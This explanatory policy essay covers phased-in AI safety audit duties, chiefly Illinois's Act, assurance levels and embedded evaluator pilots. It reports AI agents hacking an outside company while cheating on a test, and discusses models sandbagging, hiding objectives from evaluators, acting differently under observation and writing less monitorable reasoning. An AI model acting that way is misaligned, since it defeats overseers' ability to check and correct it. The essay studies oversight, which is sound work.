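# Phasing in AI safety obligations before compliance can be verified

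## Why a duty may be written before anyone can check it

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside party every year to audit how they manage catastrophic risk. The audits begin in 2028, which leaves about eighteen months to work out how to do them and find qualified people.

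Most safety law pairs a duty with a way of checking it. An inspector can weigh a lorry or sample a factory's waste water. Duties on AI developers often come without such a check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed outside examination of AI companies and concluded that there is not yet a way to confirm with confidence that the companies' safety claims are accurate. Lawmakers who still want the duty can phase it in, bringing it into force in steps by date, firm, strictness or condition.

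The duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually define them by computing power and revenue. Illinois applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### Compliance capacity and verification capacity

Verification capacity means the standards, people, access and techniques needed to establish whether a firm has met a duty. Compliance capacity means the firm's ability to do what the duty requires, whether or not anyone can check it. The research agenda *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also treats achieving compliance with AI rules and measuring it as separate open problems.

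A firm may be able to comply with a duty even when nobody can verify that it has. A careful developer may fully meet a duty to let no one copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, but an outsider would struggle to confirm this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, someone can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick and be hard to detect. The reverse is also possible. If a law required a model to refuse every question on a fixed list of ten thousand trick questions about weapons, an examiner could run the list quickly, but the developer might not know how to train a model that passes. Users do get round existing safeguards, for instance by claiming to be writing a novel, an example a policy director gave in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

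Shortages of compliance capacity and verification capacity call for different uses of the time before a duty begins. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, presents the wait until 2028 as time for developers to build compliance programmes. The wait will not increase verification capacity unless somebody also uses it to write audit standards and train auditors.

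### What may be missing

Sometimes compliance can't be checked because there is no agreed standard to check it against. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His members have an obvious stake in lighter rules, but independent researchers describe the same gap. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing AI regulation. A developer generally has to have some safety policy, so an auditor may only be able to check whether the company followed rules it wrote itself. Many documents have "standard" or "framework" in the title. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on securing AI systems, lists several and still finds that regulators lack practical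 ways to tell whether an organisation complies with them.

Qualified checkers with access may also be scarce. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the verification bodies that the strongest state proposals call for. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that independent auditors have weak legal protection if a company sues them. Access is a separate obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite an experiment in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. But under current law, independent verifiers do not get the access to a model's internals that such a test needs.

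The hardest case is a duty that no existing technique can check. Suppose a law requires proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu observe that a model which conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record of behaviour as a model which never had it. If both models are equally likely to produce a given set of test results, those results do not change the odds of which one is being tested, and neither would ten times as many tests of the same kind. Tests may still expose a model that conceals its objective imperfectly. The argument applies only to claims that something hidden is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behaviour are often good enough for demographic bias or a narrow limit on capability.

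Shortages of standards or auditors can be fixed with time more reliably than a lack of verification techniques. A committee can write a standard, a university can train auditors, and a statute can compel access. California has started this work. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that the governor signed one law setting standards for verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. Such work is slow, and standards bodies tend to take years to revise their standards while AI capabilities change within months, but money and a deadline do speed it up.

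A law cannot guarantee a scientific breakthrough by a given date, and *AI Security Priorities* predicts that some forms of assessment will need technical breakthroughs that have not happened yet. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as their subject widens from a single model to a system and then to many interacting agents. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If that continues, a legislature that waits for reliable methods could find them further off in two years than they are today.

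### Risk, verification and duty as three dates

Suppose that the risk becomes serious in January 2027 (date R), that checking becomes possible in January 2028 (date V), and that a legislature is free to choose when the duty begins (date D).

If it chooses July 2026, the duty is already in force when the risk becomes serious, but nobody can tell whether developers are meeting it throughout 2027. If it chooses July 2027, developers face no duty for the first six months of serious risk, and nobody can check their compliance for the next six. If it chooses July 2028, auditors can check compliance from the duty's first day, but developers face no duty for the first eighteen months of serious risk, including the last six, when auditors could already have checked compliance.

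| Duty begins (D) | Serious risk with no duty | Serious risk with a duty nobody can check | Time from R until a checkable duty is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | none | 12 months | 12 months |
| July 2027 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| July 2028 | 18 months | none | 18 months |

The last column equals max(V, D) − R. When V falls after R, no choice of D can bring that figure below V − R, which is twelve months here. An earlier D replaces months without a duty with months under an unchecked duty, which may help a good deal but doesn't narrow the gap between R and V. To narrow it, governments and companies can make V earlier by building verification capacity sooner, or make R later by delaying the activity that creates the risk.

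In practice, nobody knows R in advance, and progress in AI can bring it closer. Each duty also has its own V. It is already possible to check whether a company has published a safety plan, but a check for hidden objectives may have no V that anyone can name. If a legislature promises to start such a duty once checking becomes possible, the duty has no definite start date. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* concedes that rules that wait until AI tools make compliance cheap carry a similar risk, because dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools do.

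### The case for writing the duty early

V also depends partly on the law itself, which is the best reason to legislate before checking is possible. Outside evaluators of AI are mostly small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that their problem "as always, is money". A legal duty to buy audits gives them customers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* makes the same point about software. Once a law has passed, developers can expect a market for compliance tools, even if the law does not bind until later. A legislature can therefore create that expectation years before D.

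Early duties also preserve evidence. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late if nobody made records when the events happened. A technique invented in 2029 can reveal something about a 2027 model only if the developer kept the model, its training logs and its test results. The Illinois retention rules are narrow by that measure because they don't cover the model or the logs. They require a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and to keep anything it redacted from its published documents for five years.

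Writing a duty early also matters for liability. If the law required nothing at the time of an accident, a court cannot later ask whether the company complied. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany notes that companies also benefit because they learn in advance which rules will apply to them. He also warns that lawmakers who wait may face a problem too large to slow down and an industry rich enough to capture the regulatory process.

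Political support may not last either. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California's two laws followed a year in which AI agents, during tests of their hacking ability, attacked business and government websites. Such majorities are worth using, though later legislation can undo what they pass. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

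### The case for waiting

Firms may respond to a duty no one can check by producing paperwork. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing certain AI systems can correctly interpret the output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no threshold for accuracy and no method of verification. A company can supply saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced the answer. These satisfy a permissive reading of the text but do not give an overseer good grounds to believe she understands the system. Seth and Sankarapu call a compliance claim like this fragile, meaning that an independent party cannot reproduce the check or the evidence does not support the conclusion people draw from it. A fragile claim may still be true, but it does harm when buyers and regulators trust it more than they should.

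Brundage and colleagues, who favour requiring audits in some form, accept that "asking the impossible" encourages corner-cutting. They consider the top two levels of their own scale of audit confidence, the AI Assurance Levels, out of reach for now. The objection about corner-cutting is strongest against duties that no existing technique can verify. When the technique exists but auditors are scarce, a later start date or a smaller first group of firms largely answers it.

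A premature law can also fix the wrong standard in place. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) expects the first harmonised standards under the AI Act to set interpretations that will be hard to reverse in later revisions. (A harmonised standard is a European technical standard; firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.) The drafters took their method from product safety, where an assessor examines a finished product before sale, but AI agents can change after sale in ways that affect compliance. The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which allows more time to finish the standards but does not by itself correct their design. Brundage and colleagues suggest durable goals with methods that auditors can revise. This lowers the risk of a bad standard becoming permanent but leaves firms less certain what will count as compliance.

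The remaining objection is cost, which is hardest on small firms because they have less revenue to pay for legal and testing staff. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the EU's general privacy law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave. But that law covered businesses of every size, so the figure is a poor guide to statutes that exempt all but the largest developers. An Illinois start-up with $5 million in revenue, for example, will not have to buy one of the audits. The objection is much stronger against broad laws on the use of AI in hiring or lending, which may require a small business to pay for a test that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

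### What an unchecked duty can still do

A duty can change behaviour to some extent before anyone can check compliance, which weakens the case for waiting. A company deciding whether to break a rule has to weigh the penalty against the chance of getting caught, and even without auditors, an employee might disclose the violation or an accident might lead to an investigation.

In Illinois, the following rules apply from January 2027, a year before the audits start. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith. An insider who has seen an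 alarming test result can therefore expose a false public claim without an audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose paying bounties to people who reveal what a company has withheld from its auditors.

Insiders can report only what they know. If no technique can detect a hidden objective, the company's own engineers are as unable to find one as the regulator is. Fear of dismissal further limits what insiders report. CNBC reported that two of three employees OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, the Illinois protection would not obviously help in such a dispute, because it covers disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

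Penalties after an incident also have limits. Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so it would deter little even if detection were certain. Ordinary liability could cost far more. The Act gives injured people no right to sue over a breach of its terms, but it preserves their existing remedies, and a plaintiff might use a company's published safety plan as evidence that the company knew of precautions it failed to take. Damages still depend on someone having been harmed and on the company being able to pay. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A judgment after such an incident may warn other developers, but it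 comes too late for the people the duty was meant to protect.

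## What can be verified about AI developers, and what cannot yet

An outside examiner can already find out whether a released model will write working attack code under standard tests. Establishing that the developer isn't secretly training another model is much harder. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they can give in their conclusions. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

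The scale rises from audits of single systems to audits of whole companies because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still be wrong about the developer. She might find the public chatbot well controlled while the company runs a research model with wider permissions internally, or she might test a model shortly before an engineer relaxes one of its filters. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered those agents.

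### The four AI Assurance Levels

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors examine one system. They query several versions of the model through an API, an interface for outside software. They can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and switch off the filters that block certain requests. They run their own private tests for dangerous capabilities, try to bypass the safeguards, and interview key staff about reporting lines. This can expose dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a company's policies and its documentation. But the auditors take the company's formal statements largely at face value, so they can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. They may also miss capabilities that only skilled prompting brings out. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit.

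At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. They re-run a sample of the company's own tests to check that it reported the results honestly. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Such an audit can catch negligence, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. It would probably not catch a determined fraud, because the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not deceiving them.

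AAL-3, or high assurance, gives auditors full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They also compare the company's computing capacity with the work it declares. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the computing its chips performed in a month, the auditors ask what happened to the other 20%. These checks should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They could still miss tampering by the company with the monitoring equipment, or chips altered before delivery.

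At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditors assume that a rich and motivated company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect sites at short notice, chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they have run, and examiners destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. The remaining blind spots are evasion methods that nobody has thought of and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control for this level and suggest that an AI agreement between the United States and China might need it.

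They gave the following estimates in January 2026 and described the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length of the engagement | When it could be ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Already achievable | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods | About $1 million or more |
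| AAL-3 | Several years | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Possibly late 2027, if large investments begin soon | Several million dollars a year |

The level a law needs depends on how it words the duty. An AAL-1 audit can check compliance with a duty to keep a released model from giving certain kinds of help with cyberattacks, at least against standard methods of asking. A duty to follow the company's own release procedure needs AAL-2, because someone has to compare the procedure with what staff did. If a law forbids training runs above some size without notice, only AAL-3 gives much confidence that no such run took place. The Illinois audit duty would therefore need something close to AAL-2 if its auditors are to examine what companies do as well as what their documents say.

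Even AAL-4, the top of the scale, leaves the problem of hidden objectives unsolved. It addresses deception by the company, but the company's own engineers may be unable to detect a hidden objective. Brundage and colleagues write that the uncertainties remaining at AAL-3 include unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques (methods for making a model pursue its developer's intentions).

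### Evidence on the first two estimates

As of December 2026, the dates for AAL-1 and AAL-2 have passed. Pilots of AAL-1 already existed when the claim about it was made. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of GPT-5 in which assessors used early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and several organisations read its chain of thought. This matches much of the technical access that AAL-1 requires. However, the contracts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, which limited their independence.

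Parts of what AAL-2 calls for appeared on schedule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of AI agents inside those companies acting against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which an auditor limited to released products cannot see. However, the assessment window was four weeks, while AAL-2 calls for months.

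METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research, which the company had published in a risk report in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what the reviewers saw: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review had some effect on what the public could read, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the published report in the ways the updated review anticipated. This kind of review can find flaws in an argument, but auditors need access inside the company to check whether the facts behind it are true.

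Progress on protecting secrets is harder to judge. A developer may refuse access because an auditor could leak its methods, and an auditor may withhold test questions because the developer could train a model to pass them. Secure computing can protect both by running the test in a sealed environment. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that had worked only on small systems not in commercial use. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a later confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement under which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". These methods protect a fixed set of questions well but help less when an auditor needs to read internal messages and follow up on anything odd.

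### What became of the pledges to host evaluators

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and question the people who build it, so the pledges in effect offered the access that AAL-2 requires. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

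Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one organisation. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

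Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The company's plan has three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the upper two can publish without permission. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since details of how a company trains its models may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the risk.

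OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September the company published the areas and principles it wanted outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
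- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

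Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the conditions fall well short of an employee's access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual staff and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce has editorial control of the rest of its report and will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so outsiders will learn little about them from this pilot, although the Hugging Face break-in showed that such systems can do damage outside the company.

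Conversations with staff are restricted too. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's pre-approval, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these rules, an engineer who wants to report a dangerous shortcut would have good reason to stay quiet.

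The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for anyone planning a legal audit duty, because a statutory auditor would have to check exactly that. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some evidence supports this, since both OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and short pilots are a reasonable way to test security arrangements before outsiders see more. But OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-level access in September, and the company had not provided it by December.

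These programmes suggest that the AAL-2 estimate was roughly right about technique but about half a year too early about access. METR's position at Anthropic probably meets most of the AAL-2 description, but it began in October and is at one company. The OpenAI pilots provide some AAL-2 materials, such as safety case documents, under tighter limits. The other condition, standard methods, has not been met. A group of evaluators has written a standard, AEF-1, that covers matters such as independence and the disclosure of limits on access, but evaluators can meet it without using the same tests as each other.

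AAL-3 now looks very unlikely by early 2027. It requires auditors to have the authority to examine anything, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, and Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models. Both companies could lift those restrictions without any scientific advance, though reliably accounting for all of a company's computing would still be technically difficult.

### Who does the checking and who pays

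Almost every arrangement involves the same few organisations. METR has staff inside Anthropic, is due to assess OpenAI's largest training run and helped to document the Hugging Face break-in. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating similar incidents at Anthropic. If METR lost its funding or the trust of one developer, several of these checks would stop at once.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using accounting firms, law firms and computer security testers alongside specialist evaluators. An early example is Accenture, a large consulting company that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. But Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they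 assess. Large firms can supply people quickly, but they are also the most likely to have other services to sell to the developer.

Transluce avoids part of this conflict by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think that separating payment from results is necessary but too weak, since an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if she writes a harsh report. In other fields, rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers. A firm whose only income was equal fees from eight of them would get 12.5% from each, and a firm with four such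 clients would get 25%.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't depend on the company being audited. The nonprofits' use of their own funds is the most visible step so far. This works for pilots, but audits required by law every year would need money that doesn't depend on donors' continued interest. One solution would be a levy on all developers, paid into a fund that hires the auditors.

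Requiring auditors to be independent also shrinks the pool of qualified people. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would audit, and former employees can't always sell quickly because several of those companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction instead of waiting out a long cooling-off period.

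Suppose that a law requires annual audits of eight developers and that each audit takes ten people six months. The audits would need 8 × 10 × 0.5 = 40 person-years of skilled labour every year. The team size and duration are assumptions, and doubling either would double the total. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, amounts to two person-years, a twentieth of the estimate. Forty person-years is tiny for an accounting network but large for a field made up mainly of small nonprofits, especially as developers compete to hire the same people.

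The cost estimates may also be too low. Each of these audits takes five person-years, so a price of $1 million leaves $200,000 per person-year to cover salary, computing, security and overheads. That seems low for people who could work at a frontier developer. The AAL-2 estimate does say "or more", and the actual cost may be well above $1 million. Eight audits a year at $1 million each would bring in only $8 million, which is unlikely to persuade many firms to train people for a new profession. Demand from insurers, government purchasers or smaller developers would make that investment easier to justify.

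### Accrediting auditors and overseeing them

A legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role, so newcomers could train on real audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting many of these newcomers from universities, since graduate students and professors often have the technical skills and may welcome the income.

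A nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies, would oversee the auditors. It would set standards subject to government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from audit firms that do poor work. It could inspect an audit by giving a second team the same access and checking whether that team reaches the same conclusion. This would be a strong test, but it would draw on the same small pool of people. If the overseer repeated one of the eight audits in the example each year, it would need another five person-years.

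An overseer could also make auditing less risky as a business. A firm with little protection against lawsuits might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who follow recognised good practice, but not so much that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope.

California's new laws adopt part of this programme. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the framework. The law establishes independent verification organisations, with appropriate expertise, to assess AI systems and models. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

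An earlier version of SB 813 was more ambitious. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have created a standards and safety commission to write one set of standards for compliance with existing law and a more demanding set for developers that go substantially beyond it. McNerney's office says the law gives the work to an existing agency instead. The work may start sooner that way, but an agency with many other duties could struggle to hire people who can write technical standards for frontier models.

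SB 813 is voluntary, so it doesn't require developers to buy assessments. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described an earlier draft of AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for audits carried out under any state statute. Under that design, the registry matters most when another law requires an audit. California is therefore building a supply of auditors before creating much demand for them. This order makes sense if lawmakers later want to require audits, but few firms will register and train staff for audits that may never be required.

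### How capacity can shrink

Even with standards and accreditation in place, verification capacity can also decline, because methods that worked on earlier models can fail on better ones.

One cause is that tests become too easy. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In 2026 it acknowledged that its tasks could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. If the longest task in a test takes an expert ten hours and a new model completes nearly everything, evaluators can't tell whether the model's limit is twelve hours or two hundred. To find out, they need longer tasks, and skilled people have to attempt each one first to establish how long it takes. Fifty tasks of a hundred hours each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Until the longer tasks were ready, a law that attached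 duties to a model's measured capability would be hard to apply.

Another cause is that the evidence auditors rely on becomes less informative. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Auditors read chains of thought because a model that plans to cheat may write the plan down. METR's pilot with four developers and the Transluce project at OpenAI both depend on access to them. If models write down less of their reasoning, or write it in a form people can't follow, auditors must look for the same evidence in the model's internal activity. They could then need AAL-2 or AAL-3 access, and better techniques for reading that activity than the immature ones available now, to reach the confidence that an AAL-1 audit gave the year before.

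Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. A good result is then weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it detects no oversight. Even without this problem, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the test setting.

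AI could also help auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of some audit work, and a model that can read a million lines of logs would ease the shortage of auditors. They add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the consequences of missing something become more serious, which could cancel the saving. An auditor who uses one model to examine another must also check that the first is reliable, using the same imperfect tests.

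Individual audits expire because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a yearly report may describe a system that has since changed. They want certificates to lapse when something important changes, with automatic monitoring between full audits. But the field has not agreed how large a change should count, so a regulator can't yet say exactly when an audit stops being evidence about the current model.

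## Duties with a start date fixed in the law

A fixed start date is a calendar date in the law on which a duty begins, whether or not compliance can be verified by then. It is meant partly to make developers and auditors prepare in advance. When the date arrives, the legislature can keep the date or move it, so firms decide how much to invest partly by guessing which it will do.

Law firms are already advising developers to prepare for Illinois's 2028 audit date. Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises them to look for audit firms now and to consider whether cybersecurity auditors could learn enough about frontier models in time. A trial audit would help the developer learn to comply and the auditor learn to verify compliance.

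### Which Illinois duties begin in 2027

Published summaries of the Illinois law give conflicting start dates. The law firm Cooley and CBS News' *Illinois Governor JB Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* both give 1 January 2028 for the whole law. Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists the audits among measures starting in January 2027 but omits their later start date.

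Under Section 99 of the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any duty without its own date begins then. Only two duties have a 2028 date.

| Start date | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Every frontier developer | Publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblower protections |
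| 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | File a statement of their owners and contacts, pay a share of the state's costs, send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, and run an anonymous reporting channel |
| 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk |
| 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later | Large frontier developers | Hire an independent auditor every year |

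From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarise the risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but it doesn't require a framework until 2028. Most developers will have one anyway, because California's law has required it since January 2026.

The 90-day rule matters for companies that become large frontier developers as their revenue grows. Suppose a company that has already trained a frontier model first earns more than $500 million in 2028. The Act looks at revenue in the preceding calendar year, so the company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. Its audit duty begins 90 days later, on 1 April, but it gets no grace period for the framework.

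The Act sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit. On a plain reading, a developer could hire an auditor in December 2028 and receive the audit report well into 2029. It would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency that administers the Act must submit its first report, including any recommended changes to the Act, by 1 January 2029. The agency may therefore have to recommend changes before it has seen a full round of audits.

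### What the auditors must examine

The summaries also differ on the audit's scope. Skadden, Latham & Watkins and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks. The Act's text supports that reading, because Section 10 calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The rules on incident reports, ownership statements and whistleblowers are in other sections.

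Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident and tells the state two weeks later. The auditor has to examine whether the company followed its own procedure for responding to incidents, because Section 10 requires the framework to describe one. She does not have to check whether the company met the 72-hour reporting deadline or punished an employee for speaking up. A developer could pay for a wider audit, but the Act doesn't require one.

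Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the professional rules for auditing financial statements, which require an auditor to be independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence and document it. Most of these requirements carry over to AI. But financial auditors also rely on separate accounting principles that define what correct accounts look like. AI auditors have no equivalent, so they have no accepted basis for deciding how many attempts to bypass a safeguard are enough, or how often it may fail before they should report a problem.

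The Act neither defines the phrase nor directs an agency to write the missing standards. A court might take it to mean the general discipline of auditing, or whatever methods AI auditors commonly use by 2028. On the second reading, the first few audits would largely create the standard for later ones. Methods could then improve without a change in the law, which suits a fast-moving field. But the first auditors, whom the developers choose and pay, would have great influence over the standard.

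Megan Stokes, state director of a technology industry association, told CBS News that nobody has done this type of audit before. She worries that people will treat it as a "security blanket" without knowing what the auditor looked at. Daniel Didech, a state representative who defends the law, replied that companies currently write their own safety plans and decide whether those plans are good enough. Both have a point, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its plan but has few standards for judging whether the plan is good enough.

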